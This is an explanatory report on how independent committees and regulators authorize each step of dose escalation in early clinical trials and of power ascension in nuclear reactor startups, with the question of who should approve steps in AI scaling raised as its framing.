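# Independent bodies that authorize each escalation step in clinical trials and reactor startups, and what they imply for AI scaling

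## What does it mean to authorize a step, and which bodies do it?

Step-by-step authorization controls a hazardous activity by splitting a planned increase into stages. The people in charge stop at each stage to gather results, and continue only after a named person or body has reviewed those results and agreed. Drug developers work this way in early clinical trials, where the dose rises from one group of participants (a cohort) to the next. Nuclear operators do the same when they start a new or rebuilt reactor and bring it up to full power, a process called power ascension. AI companies also scale in steps, each adding training compute, capability, autonomy or deployment, which raises the same question of who should have to agree before the next step begins.

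### Why the increase comes in steps

Nobody can fully predict how a human body or a reactor will respond at the next level, so each level is partly a test for the one above it.

A drug's maker has to predict how people will respond from tests on animals and cells in a dish. EMA's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), the European Medicines Agency's advice on first trials in humans, attributes the uncertainty to gaps in knowledge of how the drug acts, a lack of biomarkers (measurable signs of its effect), and animal models that may not resemble people closely enough. The guideline describes early development as an effort to reduce this uncertainty one study at a time.

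Two accidents shaped that advice, and *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*, a conference report, describes both. In March 2006, the first dose of an antibody called TGN1412 set off cytokine release syndrome, a runaway immune reaction, in healthy volunteers. EMA's original guideline followed. In January 2016, a French trial of a compound called BIA 10-2474 left one volunteer dead and five in hospital, according to RAPS (2016), a society for regulatory affairs professionals. Researchers had already tested other drugs of the same type in people, but those tests turned out to be a poor guide to the compound's risks. EMA revised the guideline after the French trial.

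Reviews between doses cannot prevent harm at the first dose, which is when TGN1412 harmed participants in 2006. The protections against that kind of failure are a low starting dose and sentinel dosing, in which one participant receives the drug while the others wait.

Reactor engineers start with better predictions, since they can calculate in detail how a core should behave, but they still have to check the calculations. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance, *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), the aims of startup testing include validating the analytical models and verifying the assumptions that engineers use to predict how the plant would respond to accidents. The guidance also gives two practical reasons for going slowly. Operators should order the tests so that safety never depends entirely on untested equipment, and a design fault is easier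 to repair in a reactor that has run only at low power, because less radioactive material has built up inside it.

Some things can be learned only at the highest step. When the new French reactor Flamanville 3 first reached 100% power in December 2025, its operator, EDF, said it could now test equipment and take measurements at that level, according to World Nuclear News' *Flamanville EPR reaches full power*.

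### A trial and a reactor startup

*A phase 1b, multicentre, dose escalation, safety and pharmacokinetics study of tilvestamab* gives a simple example of the sequence in a trial. Patients with ovarian cancer received an experimental drug at 1, 3 or 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, with one cohort for each dose. Each cohort began with one patient, the sentinel, and three more joined if no safety concern appeared for up to 48 hours. A committee then reviewed the cohort's safety results from the first 28-day treatment cycle and measurements of how the body had absorbed and cleared the drug (pharmacokinetics), and decided whether the next cohort could start.

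Trials in healthy volunteers usually also move from single doses to repeated ones. In *TRUE-1*, a trial of the snakebite treatment unithiol in Kenyan adults, one member of each later cohort receives the dose before the other seven. Those seven wait at least 24 hours at first, and at least three days later in the trial. Repeated dosing cannot begin until a safety board has reviewed the pharmacokinetic data.

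The protocol, which sets out how a trial will run, also contains stopping rules that halt dosing or escalation when a predefined condition occurs. In healthy volunteers, the EMA expects a halt after one serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or after severe but non-serious reactions in two members of the same cohort. Cancer trials commonly count dose-limiting toxicities instead, side effects that the protocol defines in advance as severe enough to weigh against a higher dose.

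*Initial Test Program* sets out the startup of the South Texas Project Electric Generating Station, a plant with two reactors. Fuel loading could begin only after the NRC had issued an operating license. The crew loaded fuel assemblies one at a time and measured the neutron count after each. Once the first eight were in, loading had to stop immediately if a single addition unexpectedly doubled the count on every responding detector, or multiplied it by five on any one of them. Like the stopping rules in a drug trial, this rule is useful because its thresholds are fixed before schedule pressure can influence them.

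The next step was first criticality, the point at which the chain reaction sustains itself. Control rods and the boron in the cooling water both absorb neutrons, so operators approached criticality by withdrawing the rods and diluting the boron. After physics tests at low power, the reactor went through plateaus at 30, 50, 75 and 100% of its rated output, with an extra one at 90% for Unit 1. Staff evaluated the tests at each plateau, and the plant manager approved the move to the next.

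### The parties and the reviewers

The sponsor of a trial is the company or institution that starts and manages it and arranges the funding. Sponsors often hire a contract research organization to do part of the work, but they remain responsible for it under EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the European text of the international standard for running trials. An investigator is the doctor who runs the trial at a site and is responsible for the participants there. An ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board) must approve the protocol before anyone enrolls. The drug regulator reviews protocols and data and inspects the places where the work is done.

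In a reactor startup, the operator is the company that holds the license, so US documents call it the licensee. The reactor vendor designs and supplies the reactor and sends people to help start it, as Westinghouse did in South Texas. The nuclear regulator grants the license and inspects the plant. Reactor startups have no equivalent of an ethics committee.

Four kinds of body review the results between steps:

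- A **safety review committee (SRC)**, usually made up of sponsor staff and investigators, decides on each dose increase in an early trial.
- A **data monitoring committee (DMC)**, also called a data and safety monitoring board, is a group of outside experts that reviews a trial's accumulating results and advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop.
- A **plant operations review committee (PORC)** consists of a nuclear plant's own managers and specialists, who review procedures, test results and safety questions.
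- A **regulator with hold points** has set stages past which work may not proceed without its agreement, as Canada's nuclear regulator does at four points when a rebuilt reactor returns to service.

The names vary more than this list suggests. The reviewers in the tilvestamab trial were called a protocol steering committee. *CAR T cells with dual targeting of CD19 and CD22* describes a leukemia trial with both an inside and an outside group. The inside group, a "safety evaluation committee" of principal investigators and sponsor staff, was due to meet at set points in every cohort. The outside group, two physicians and a statistician, was due to meet only if the trial hit one of its safety stopping criteria, so routine dose increases did not need its review. The meaning of "hold point" also varies. IAEA (2026), a draft licensing guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, uses the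 term for stops that national law or the regulator imposes, while the NRC's startup guidance uses it for stops that the operator sets for itself.

### From advice to veto

Reviewers differ in how much authority they have over a step. Those with the least can only recommend, and someone else decides. In the *Acute High Dose Melatonin for Encephalopathy of the Newborn (ACUMEN) Study*, a trial in babies with brain injury, a safety board reviews the data after each cohort of three infants and advises the trial's steering committee on whether to raise the dose.

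A non-objection is a regulator's statement that it does not oppose the next step. The operator still makes the decision and is responsible for it, but first waits to hear whether the regulator sees a problem.

Formal consent reverses the default, since the step may not start without documented approval. *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations* (2024), an earlier draft of the IAEA guide, describes authorization as written permission from a governmental body. Consent can be worded like a non-objection. When the French nuclear regulator ASNR let Flamanville 3 go past 25% power, one ground it gave in *Flamanville EPR* (2025) was that it had found nothing likely to jeopardize the increase. The decision was still consent, because EDF's license barred the increase until ASNR had approved it.

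A veto goes further. Its holder can stop the work without waiting for a request, even after an earlier approval, and nobody on the project can overrule the decision. Ethics committees have something close to this power, since the international standard says they may suspend or terminate an approval they gave, though that decision can be appealed.

Only the trial's protocol determines how much authority a committee has; the type of committee does not. The board in the melatonin trial only advises, but in the trial reported in *Safety and immunogenicity of novel respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) vaccines*, an independent committee of the same type had to give formal approval before the dose could go up.

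### One approval for the plan, or one for each step

Outside reviewers can also approve a whole sequence in advance and leave decisions about individual steps to people inside the project, as in most early drug trials. The ethics committee and the regulator review a protocol, and the sponsor then escalates the dose within it. *Protocol of a first-in-human clinical trial*, for an antibody against colorectal cancer, sets the starting dose at 50 micrograms and lets the SRC decide each later dose after 21 days of observation at the previous one. Changes outside the protocol's criteria must go back to the outside reviewers.

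American reactor startups follow a similar pattern. The NRC's staff evaluates the test program as part of the license application. Under the 2013 guidance, operators of pressurized-water reactors then set their own hold points at roughly 25, 50 and 75% power and designate people to approve the results at each. The NRC oversees the process through inspections, and it instructs its inspectors to check, among other things, that the plant's safety review committee has approved the startup test procedures.

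France instead authorized Flamanville 3 in steps. After receiving the license in May 2024, EDF still needed separate agreements to start the chain reaction, to pass 25% of full power, and to pass 80%. Nuclear Engineering International's *Flamanville EPR approved for start up* compares the first of these to the agreement a French reactor needs before restarting from a maintenance outage.

| Stage at Flamanville 3 | Regulator's agreement | Stage reached |
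|---|---|---|
| First chain reaction | After the May 2024 license | September 3, 2024 |
| Above 25% power | January 31, 2025 | April 2025 |
| Above 80% power | December 12, 2025 | December 2025, with full power on December 14 |

The dates of the stages come from ASNR's report on 2025, and Enerdata's *1.65 GW Flamanville reactor achieves full output for first time (France)* gives the date of the last approval. ASNR took ten days to answer the request to pass 25%, which EDF filed on January 21 and supplemented on January 29, and the reactor then took until April to pass that level. Requiring consent at each step seems not to have to delay an operator for long. But ten days understates the work involved, because ASNR's inspectors had been at work in the plant for months before the request arrived.

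An outside body that approves a plan once does so before any results exist, so it has to trust the people running the project to interpret them properly later. If it approves each step instead, it sees the results while it can still stop the next increase. This takes more of its members' time, and they have to know the project well enough to judge the data quickly.

### Five questions about independence

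An answer can bind without being independent. At South Texas the shift managers, who were employees of the operator, could forbid or terminate any test that endangered people or equipment. The melatonin trial's safety board has the opposite combination, since outsiders serve on such boards but this one can only advise. To call a reviewer "independent" therefore says too little. Five questions separate what the word runs together:

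1. Who appoints and pays the reviewers?
2. Do they work on the project?
3. Who prepares the data they see?
4. Does their answer bind?
5. Who may change the criteria?

Who appoints and pays a reviewer matters because a reviewer who hopes for another contract has a reason to please whoever awards it. The international trial standard defines an independent data monitoring committee as a body that the sponsor may establish, and the sponsor of the leukemia trial set up both its inside and outside committees. So "independent" in a committee's name usually means that its members don't work on the project, but the sponsor may still have appointed them.

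Investigators have examined the participants and plant engineers know the equipment, so they may catch what an outsider would miss, but they also want the project to succeed. Under the trial standard, only ethics committee members who are independent of both the sponsor and the investigator should vote. EMA's 2017 guideline is much less strict about the group that decides on dose increases. Sponsors should state each member's relation to them in the protocol and should consider including experts from outside the study.

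Even a reviewer with no ties to the project depends on the information it receives. In the melatonin trial, the sponsor verifies the safety data against the original records before the board sees the data. EDF likewise supplied the test results for Flamanville 3, but ASNR also analyzed the significant events that EDF had reported and carried out a dedicated inspection for the test in which the reactor lost all external power.

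A reviewer's answer can range from advice to a binding veto. It also matters who controls the criteria, because a binding review is worth little if the party under review can rewrite the test. Under EMA's guideline, a protocol may let the sponsor take longer to review the data before a dose increase if something unexpected turns up, but shortening the review should always require a substantial amendment, which is a change to the protocol that needs new outside approval.

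## Who decides whether a trial may raise the dose?

In most early trials, a safety review committee (SRC) decides on each dose increase within the approved protocol. The committee consists of sponsor staff and investigators, so largely the same people give a dose and judge whether it was safe.

### From one cohort to the next

In *Beyond the IDMC*, Kosov, Kloss and Bradley (2026) describe how the decision is usually made. All three work for PSI, a contract research organization, and such firms sometimes supply a member of the committee. The paper is a practitioners' guide and does not measure what committees do.

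The wait before a decision to raise the dose begins when the last participant in the cohort receives the drug. In cancer trials it typically lasts 21 to 28 days, while the investigators watch for dose-limiting toxicities. If one appears early, the committee can meet at once to decide whether to enlarge the cohort or suspend escalation.

When the observation period ends, data staff check and summarize the results, and a coordinator sends them to the SRC's members. They receive a history of each participant, with laboratory results, heart tracings and, where relevant, drug levels in the blood. They also know who received the drug and who received a placebo. A data monitoring committee (DMC) in a large trial works mainly from tables of totals, which would be of little use for a cohort of three. Because the trial is still running, the SRC's data may be less complete and less thoroughly checked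 than the final database.

Kosov and colleagues recommend meeting by teleconference within 72 hours of the data becoming available. The members can raise the dose, keep it where it is, lower it or suspend dosing. After the decision is documented and the sponsor sends it to the trial sites, the next cohort can start. A step in a cancer trial therefore takes at least about a month. Nearly all of that time is spent watching the participants, and the meeting adds a few days.

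### Who sits on the committee, and whether its decision is final

Kosov and colleagues note that there is no widely accepted definition of an SRC and propose their own. A typical committee includes the sponsor's medical monitor (the physician who follows safety across the whole trial), a clinical pharmacologist, and investigators from the sites that have enrolled at least one participant. The research firm's medical monitor may also join. A statistician may advise but should not vote.

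Kosov and colleagues would add one or two members from outside the trial, because an investigator's presence raises doubts about bias and because the investigators and the sponsor's staff may never have seen a rare or new kind of toxicity. They also warn that the membership can be unstable. Few investigators take part early on, when only a few sites have enrolled anyone, and in a large trial there may later be too many to assemble quickly. For trials with more than ten sites, they advise choosing the investigators in advance.

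According to the same paper, the committee's decisions are typically final and take effect at once. That is true of some trials but not all. In the kidney cancer trial reported in *Casdatifan shows durable response linked to HIF-2α biology in kidney cancer*, the committee that reviewed each dose was not independent of the sponsor and could only inform the sponsor's decision. Investigators, company staff and two ophthalmologists from outside the project decide jointly on each increase in *HORNBILL*, a trial in people with diabetic eye disease.

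Outsiders have the most authority in a British trial of radiotherapy for dangerous heart rhythms. Under *Protocol of the RADIO-STAR trial*, an independent cardiologist and an independent oncologist meet after each dose level, and the dose goes up only once they are satisfied. A single serious adverse event also stops treatment of further participants until the two doctors have reviewed it.

Some trials have both an SRC and an independent board, and the board does not necessarily approve each dose change. *Phase 1 clinical trial of B-Cell Maturation Antigen (BCMA) NEX-T®* describes a trial of a cell therapy for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. An independent board reviewed the data periodically, but an SRC of investigators, working with the sponsor, decided whether to raise or lower the dose.

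### What the European guideline requires

The European Medicines Agency's 2017 guideline sets out how sponsors in Europe should plan these decisions. Two accidents led to it. In the TGN1412 trial of 2006, researchers dosed six volunteers at the same time, as *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* recounts, so they could not learn from the first reaction. In the BIA 10-2474 trial of 2016, researchers raised the daily dose from 20 to 50 milligrams, and the first serious reaction occurred on the fifth day. Scrip's *French Trial Tragedy* reported that dosing continued after a volunteer had gone into hospital.

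Under the guideline, sponsors need not include outsiders on the committee, but they should disclose members' ties to them. The rules on procedure are stricter. The committee must put its conclusions in writing before the trial moves on, with a record of the quality checks on the data. Members should review all the earlier cohorts as well as the latest one, because some harms appear late. In the guideline's example, a trial requires 48 hours of safety data before each dose increase, and a participant falls ill on day seven. The illness would come too late for the committee's first decision, but the committee could consider it at the next.

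Sponsors may sometimes raise the dose with incomplete measurements of drug levels, but never with incomplete safety data. The protocol should also set the minimum number of participants who must complete their visits before the committee can decide.

Under the minimum stopping rules for healthy volunteers, one "serious" reaction counts as much as "severe" reactions in two people. "Serious" refers to consequences, such as death, a threat to life or a hospital stay, while "severe" refers to intensity. The protocol should define separate stopping points for an individual, a cohort, the escalation and the whole trial, though the same criteria can serve for several of them. After a stop, the sponsor may restart without an amendment only if the review reaches a conclusion that the protocol provided for. Once a dose has triggered a rule against escalation, the sponsor may give a new cohort only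 a lower or intermediate dose, not the same one again.

Trials should generally also have a ceiling on exposure, meaning how much of the drug reaches the blood. Sponsors should compare that ceiling with the highest exposure in any one participant, not the cohort's average. The French experts who investigated the 2016 accident had made a similar recommendation, according to RAPS's *ANSM committee delves into nitty gritty*. They also had reason to worry about how the trial chose its doses, because they found in ANSM's *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016) that 5 milligrams had already blocked the drug's target almost completely, whereas the animal data had pointed to a dose of 10 to 40 milligrams. A committee that looked only for side effects would have had no reason to notice this. The guideline now calls for reviewing the drug's effects on the body alongside the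 safety data, where appropriate.

The agency's web page, *Strategies to identify and mitigate risks for first-in-human and early clinical trials*, still lists the 2017 text (Revision 1) as current.

It is less certain how much the revision changed. *The New First-in-Human EMA Guideline* (Breithaupt-Grögler, Hardman and colleagues, 2019) reported a survey in which 68% of 125 respondents had made little or no change to their stopping rules, but more than 90% thought the instructions as a whole marked a change from current practice. Most respondents worked for sponsors, trial sites or research firms, so they were describing their own habits. Regulators at the same meeting were still finding faults in protocols. The German agency regularly objected to how sponsors set their stopping criteria, and the British agency's reasons for refusing to accept an application as submitted included unclear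 stopping rules.

### What a committee can learn from three to six people

Even with a careful procedure, the committee has to infer a lot from a handful of patients in the traditional design for cancer trials, called 3+3. *Intrathecal nivolumab in metastatic solid tumors with leptomeningeal disease* reports a 3+3 trial with four dose levels and a planned total of 12 to 24 patients.

Three patients receive a dose. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next cohort gets a higher dose. If one does, three more patients receive the same dose, and escalation continues only if none of those three has a dose-limiting toxicity. Escalation ends if two or more patients at the same dose have one.

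Suppose that the true risk at the current dose is one in three, so that each patient has a two-in-three chance of escaping toxicity. Suppose also that one patient's result has no bearing on another's. There are two ways to reach a higher dose:

- **None of the first three has a toxicity.** The probability is (2/3)³ = 8/27, or 29.6%.
- **One of the first three has a toxicity, and none of the next three does.** The probability of exactly one in the first three is 3 × (1/3) × (2/3)² = 12/27. Multiplying by 8/27 for the next three gives 96/729, or 13.2%.

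Together they come to 42.8%. At a dose that harms a third of the people who take it, the rule would let the trial go higher about 43% of the time. The same sum for other risks gives these results:

| True risk of a dose-limiting toxicity | Chance that the rule permits a higher dose |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 33% | 43% |
| 50% | 17% |

The rule only roughly separates mild drugs from very toxic ones. A clean result in three patients is especially weak evidence, because even if the true risk were 63%, all three would escape harm about one time in twenty. Small cohorts also almost always miss rare harms. A reaction that affects one person in a hundred would not appear in a group of six patients 94% of the time.

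Newer trial designs do not necessarily base each dose decision on more patients. *Urokinase for thrombolysis in patients with acute ischemic stroke* describes a "rolling six" trial, in which doctors can enroll two to six patients at a dose without waiting for the first three to finish. This can save time, but the initial decision on each dose is still based on six patients at most.

The calculation applies to any committee. Even a panel of eminent outsiders would permit the same 43% of increases if it followed the 3+3 rule with the same six patients. To do better, a committee has to use information that the count leaves out, such as how drug levels compare across cohorts and whether milder symptoms are getting worse as the dose rises. If those look bad, it can ask for a smaller increase or more patients at the current dose, if the protocol allows it.

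Independence matters more at an earlier step, when someone decides which toxicities to count. A cancer patient's liver problem might come from the drug, the disease or another medicine. Escalation ends if two patients in six have a toxicity, but it may continue if the committee attributes one of those two cases to the disease. One debatable judgment can therefore reverse the result, and the people making that judgment usually want the trial to go on.

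### When the data are incomplete

An unrecorded toxicity has the same effect as one that the committee explains away. If one toxicity in five never reached the committee in the example above, the chance of escalating at a dose with a true risk of one in three would rise from 43% to 56%. The one-in-five figure is illustrative, but inspectors have found such gaps in real trials.

In MHRA's *Dose Escalation* (2018), an inspector from the UK's medicines regulator described what the agency's staff had found when they examined these decisions:

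- Adverse events in the patients' original records were missing from the data that the committee received, and others had no grade for severity or no judgment about their cause.
- Important laboratory results and heart tracings were absent.
- Committees did not receive drug-level measurements that the protocol required them to review.
- Sponsors could not document that anyone had checked the safety data for accuracy.
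- Some trials had no written procedure for deciding on a dose increase.

In some cases the committee missed a stopping criterion as a result and raised the dose when it should have stopped. In others the faults could easily have led to the same mistake. The inspector didn't say how often such errors occurred, but they happened in trials whose protocols a regulator and an ethics committee had approved. One company's procedure openly allowed the use of "dirty" (uncleaned) data, and neither the regulator nor the ethics committee had seen the procedure.

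The inspector traced the problem partly to the growing number of trials run at several sites. First trials in healthy volunteers traditionally took place in one specialized unit, where the principal investigator knew every participant and controlled all the records. When a trial runs at several hospitals, only the sponsor or its contractor can see everything. This weakens the usual case for having investigators on the committee, since each knows only some of the participants firsthand.

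Electronic forms had also changed the data that reached the committee. Monitors used to check paper forms against the patients' records before collecting them. With electronic forms, the sponsor gets the data sooner, but often before anyone has checked it, and busy sites may not have completed the forms by the time of the meeting. Outside laboratories also contribute results, sometimes without knowing that a dose decision depends on them.

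A sponsor may also hold back what it knows. The inspector recalled a patient's death in a 1999 American gene therapy trial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later found that the sponsor had failed to report serious side effects in earlier patients.

The MHRA expects the committee to review every participant's data from every time point unless the protocol allows less. It also expects proof that someone verified the data, and minutes showing that the principal investigators agreed to the decision. Under British law, if inaccurate data leads to a participant being harmed, an investigator who never made sure the data had been checked could not plead due diligence and might face prosecution.

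### Checking the records before the next cohort opens

Some hospitals make that check a condition of the next dose. At the cancer center of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), a standing committee oversees trials that the university's own investigators start. UCSF's *DSMP Abbreviated Templates for Protocols* (2026) requires a monitor who works for the committee to read the original medical records of every participant in the cohort before the committee can approve an increase.

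The monitor confirms that participants gave consent, met the entry criteria and received the right dose, and checks for unreported serious events and undocumented dose-limiting toxicities. The principal investigator then submits a signed report on the cohort. Within two business days, the committee's chair or a vice chair either authorizes the next cohort in writing or asks for more information. If the study team has not dealt with earlier findings by their deadline, the review is delayed.

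The full committee reviews the chair's decision at its next meeting. If it disagrees, enrollment stops while it investigates. The committee meets only every eight weeks, so some participants may receive the higher dose before the review. UCSF accepts this risk to get a fast answer.

Between 2020 and 2022 the committee approved nine dose escalations, according to a poster by a supervisor at UCSF. It also approved one interim analysis and six "safety lead-ins", in which a small first group has to finish safely before a larger trial opens. These reviews covered 73 patients. The monitors found that 4.1% of them, which would be three people, did not meet the protocol's conditions for being counted and had to be replaced. Even one such patient in a cohort of three leaves the committee with evidence from only two. Approval took about two business days from the request. The figures come from the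 staff who run the process, and the poster does not compare them with trials that lacked it.

The poster describes the process as unique among the country's comprehensive cancer centers, but UCSF may not be alone. The University of Illinois Cancer Center's monitoring plan (2023) also provides for a meeting to approve dose escalations.

This committee is independent of the trial but not of the institution. Under UCSF's *Data and Safety Monitoring Plan* (2021), the cancer center's director appoints the chair, who helps choose the other members, and they can serve indefinitely. A chair who is an investigator on the trial must leave the decision to a vice chair. The National Cancer Institute reviews the procedure, and one of its program directors approved a later version of the plan (Shafik, 2025), but nobody outside UCSF has to approve individual dose increases.

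The main advantage of UCSF's arrangement over an ordinary SRC is access to the original records. An SRC's members generally rely on a summary that the sponsor or its contractor prepared, whereas UCSF's chair gets a report from a monitor who has read the files and does not answer to the study team. This addresses the faults that the British inspectors found more directly than adding an outside expert to the meeting would.

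### Should early trials have independent boards?

Van Norman (2021) argued in *Data Safety and Monitoring Boards Should Be Required* that regulators should require an independent board in many early trials. Regulators have generally left the choice to sponsors. Under FDA guidance at the time, early studies did not usually warrant a board, though sponsors might consider one where the risk was particularly high.

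Van Norman mainly argues that early trials have changed. They used to test small groups for toxicity, and later trials showed whether the drug worked. Now a single trial may look for both, and the FDA has approved drugs on early results alone. It approved the lung cancer drug ceritinib after 58% of patients in a phase I study responded to it. Kosov and colleagues, who favor SRCs, cite a supporting count of 36 targeted cancer drugs that the FDA approved for 46 uses between 2012 and 2023 with support from trials of this kind. When an early trial can lead directly to a product, the sponsor has more to lose by stopping it.

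Many of the participants are also terminally ill. Doctors expect some of them to die during the trial whatever the drug does, so a death caused by the drug can be hard to recognize. Van Norman would require boards especially for vulnerable participants, novel or poorly understood treatments, and complicated designs. She argues that ethics committees cannot substitute for these boards because most do not actively monitor trials. They rely on the investigator's reports and lack the time and specialized knowledge to analyze the data themselves.

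The opposing case is largely about speed. *Guidelines for data and safety monitoring for clinical trials* (Dixon, Freedman and colleagues, 2006), written for the Society for Clinical Trials, covers studies that do not need a full DMC. DMCs rarely met more than twice a year, on dates fixed well in advance, while a dose-escalation trial may need an answer within days of an unexpected reaction. Members who work near one another can meet more easily at short notice. In the American AIDS trial networks, the study teams often monitored dose escalation, because someone had to review all adverse events as they came in, for example every week.

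Dixon and colleagues concluded that the study team is usually enough for a phase I trial, since the trial is short and its data are objective. They made an exception for novel treatments such as gene therapy, which may need outside reviewers. They also observed that informal monitoring had worked in a large majority of trials. That claim is hard to assess, because a committee that wrongly raises the dose will often see no toxicity afterward. If the true risk of toxicity is one in three, for instance, the next three patients may well show none even though the dose is too high.

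The FDA's draft guidance advises that sponsors should consider whether review by a DMC is practical for the particular trial, according to a law firm's summary, Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). The answer is well established for long trials and less clear for short ones. In comments to the FDA reported in RAPS's *Industry advises practical fixes*, PhRMA, the American drug industry's trade group, objected that early trials are exploratory, so the sponsor's team must see the data throughout. The measures that keep a DMC's data away from the sponsor in later trials might then serve little purpose.

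Kosov and colleagues value investigators for their firsthand knowledge of the participants' condition, which outsiders reading a summary lack. This is a good reason to include investigators in the decision, but not to exclude outsiders. The mixed committee in the eye-disease trial includes both investigators and outsiders.

Van Norman answers the objection about cost in most detail. She proposes that each safety board serve many trials at once, as hospital ethics committees already do. In one study, ethics committees that handled more than 1,000 actions a year spent about two-thirds less per action than those that handled 125 or fewer. The University of Kentucky already has a standing safety committee with physicians, a pharmacist, a statistician and a safety officer, and it brings in specialists as needed. NISS's *A “One-Size” Data Monitoring Committee Does Not Fit All* suggests a version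 for companies, made up of sponsor employees who have no part in running the trial. Such a committee would be cheaper and quicker to convene, but its members would still depend on the sponsor for their jobs.

Delay is a strong objection to a board that meets twice a year, but a much weaker one to a standing committee whose chair can act alone. UCSF's two-day turnaround is short compared with an observation period of three or four weeks, although it doesn't include the monitor's work on the records. Some trials accept a much slower pace. *Recombinant fragment of human surfactant protein D* describes a trial in premature babies in which an outside board reviews each of the first three infants at every dose before the next may join. The investigators judged the wait worthwhile for participants who cannot consent and could easily come to harm.

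Neither Van Norman nor Dixon and colleagues base their case on a comparison of trials with and without an independent board. Counting disasters would be a poor way to make that comparison because they are so rare. About 14,700 phase I trials with 305,000 participants took place in the European Union between 2005 and 2016, and RAPS reported only one severe incident in healthy volunteers besides the French one. Even a board that prevented half of such accidents would have no visible effect for years. The errors that the British inspectors found, such as a missing adverse event or a stopping criterion that nobody noticed, are probably far more common, so counting them would be a better test. For catching such errors, the case for having someone outside the study team check the records before each dose increase is stronger than the case for a fully independent board in every early trial.

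## How independent are data monitoring committees, and can they stop a trial?

A data monitoring committee (DMC) usually cannot stop a trial itself. It advises the sponsor, who decides whether to stop. The committee has influence mostly because, while a trial is running, its members are generally the only reviewers who can see whether people on the new treatment are doing better or worse than the other participants.

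Most DMCs oversee larger and later trials than safety review committees do, and at each review they consider whether to keep giving the treatment to more people. Some also oversee early trials, where their use is disputed.

### How the committees began

US federal agencies began using DMCs in the early 1960s, in large trials of treatments meant to prevent death or serious illness. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guide for sponsors, dates the formal idea to 1967, when outside advisers to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) set it out in recommendations to the National Heart Institute. Those recommendations are now known as the Greenberg report.

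The advisers proposed that experts from outside the trial watch the results as they came in. Someone had to do this, or participants might go on receiving a harmful treatment. But the people who had designed the trial and were running it could not be fully objective about early results, and they were not supposed to know which treatment was ahead.

Drug companies took up the practice widely in the 1990s, as statisticians developed better methods for examining results early. Sponsors now also use DMCs in smaller trials and in rare diseases, and some appoint a single committee for all the trials of a product.

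US regulations require a data monitoring committee only for emergency research in which investigators cannot get consent from every participant. For other trials, the sponsor decides whether to have one. The FDA strongly recommends a committee when participants are at risk of death or serious illness. If a short trial needs one, the agency suggests measures such as pausing before each dose increase to give the committee time to review the data.

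### How a committee works

A DMC works under a charter that either the sponsor or the committee drafts and the other accepts. The FDA wants every member to agree to it before the first interim analysis (a planned look at the results while the trial is still running), and ideally before anyone enrolls. The charter covers when the committee meets, who may attend, what data it receives and which recommendations it can make. It should also explain how members can be added or removed and how the FDA will learn the reasons, so a sponsor that followed this advice could not quietly dismiss a committee it disagreed with.

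The sponsor, the trial's steering committee or both appoint the data monitoring committee's members. Most are doctors who specialize in the disease or experts in running trials, and at least one should be a biostatistician. The FDA suggests considering a medical ethicist for unusually risky trials. Members may accept a fee for serving, but should have no other ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors. The FDA also advises against appointing people with strong views on the treatment, since they may be unable to interpret the results fairly.

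Another statistician, who has no vote, prepares and presents the unblinded results. Ellenberg (2012), in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity*, explains why this person should not also help run the trial. Suppose a trial is testing whether a drug improves heart failure, and another trial reports that a similar drug helps patients live longer. The sponsor might then want to make survival the main measure of success. If the statistician advising on that change has already seen that survival looks good in the sponsor's own trial, nobody can be sure the change was fair.

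Using two statisticians avoids the problem, but the one who reports to the DMC may know the trial less well. Ellenberg describes an alternative in which the trial's main statistician reports to the DMC, and a second one who has seen no results takes over only if the design has to change. The FDA prefers a separate statistician from outside the sponsor, but acknowledges that this person needs to know the trial in detail.

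Committee meetings usually have an open session and a closed session. The sponsor and investigators can attend the open session, which covers topics such as recruitment, dropouts and late data. Only the committee members and the reporting statistician attend the closed session, where they compare the treatment groups. The committee may then meet the sponsor again to deliver its recommendation.

If the committee wants no changes, its report can be a single sentence recommending that the trial continue as designed. If it wants a change, it should give its reasons and the minimum data the sponsor needs to make a reasonable decision. The sponsor may reject the advice, but staff who have seen the results will still know them. The FDA therefore suggests that sponsors also limit which of their staff see this information while they decide.

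### Why the sponsor does not see the comparison

People who know which treatment is ahead may behave differently. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft international guideline on trials with planned design changes, describes the effects as "difficult to predict and impossible to adjust for." Doctors who hear that a drug seems to be failing may enroll fewer patients, or different ones, and participants may stop taking it. A wrong early result could then cause the trial to fail.

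Early results are often wrong, and testing them repeatedly makes a false positive more likely. If a statistician tests a useless drug once at the usual 5% threshold, it will appear to work 5% of the time. With five evenly spaced tests at the same threshold, the chance that at least one is positive rises to about 14%. Committees therefore use stricter thresholds for early success, which they agree on with the sponsor in advance. They usually require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for success.

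The FDA treats a table that compares "group A" with "group B" as unblinded, even though the treatments' names are hidden, because readers may guess which is which. Changes to a trial can also reveal interim results. Some trials add participants according to a formula based on how well the drug is working so far, so anyone who knows the formula and the new recruitment target can work backward to the interim result. E20's solutions include allowing only a few possible trial sizes, keeping the formula in a confidential appendix, and telling hospitals only that recruitment has not finished.

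Someone still has to compare the groups, because some harms can't be detected otherwise. In a trial with 4,000 people in each group, if 1% of those on placebo have a heart attack and the drug raises the risk by half, there will be about 40 heart attacks on placebo and 60 on the drug. A doctor with 40 patients in the trial would expect to see about one heart attack at most, and would have no reason to blame the drug. The sponsor would learn little even from the total of 100 unless it knew the normal rate precisely.

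The committee also needs data on the drug's benefits, since a risk that is unacceptable for a useless drug may be acceptable for one that saves lives. Cytel, a company that provides statistical services to trials, warns in *Regulatory Guidance on Patient-Centric DMC Risk-Benefit Assessments* that committees often receive this data only if they request it. By asking, the committee reveals to the sponsor that it is worried about safety. Cytel recommends supplying the data routinely, and the FDA also wants committees to have it.

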